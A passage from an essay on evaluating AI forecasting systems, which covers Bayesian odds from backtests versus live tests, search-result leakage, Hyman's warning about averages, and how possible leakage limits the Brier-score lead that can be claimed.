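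Suppose the buyer gives odds of only 1 to 9 to the claim that the system is far better than superforecasters. The same backtest raises them to about 1 to 2.7 at best, or a 27% chance. A live test with a fixed plan and a 3% chance of such a flaw could raise them to 3.7 to 1, or 79%. These percentages are invented, but in El Lahib and colleagues' audit, most questions had at least one search result with a major leak, so a 30% chance of a flaw may be too low for a backtest that relies on ordinary web search.

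Hyman's warning about averages applies here too, because a system that copies market prices can earn the same Brier score as one that weighs evidence well. AI testers can investigate the cause of a score much more easily than parapsychologists could. They can hide the market price, switch off the search tool or change the type of question, and see when the skill disappears. They can then state the conditions under which it appears, as Hyman asked parapsychologists to do.

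Asking more questions can't remove the limit. Suppose a system beats superforecasters by 0.03 on the Brier score in a backtest of 10,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.002. Allowing only for luck, the true lead is probably between 0.026 and 0.034. If leaks could have added up to 0.02 to the measured lead, the true lead could be as low as 0.006. Asking four times as many questions would raise that lower figure only to 0.008, while halving the possible leakage would raise it to 0.016.
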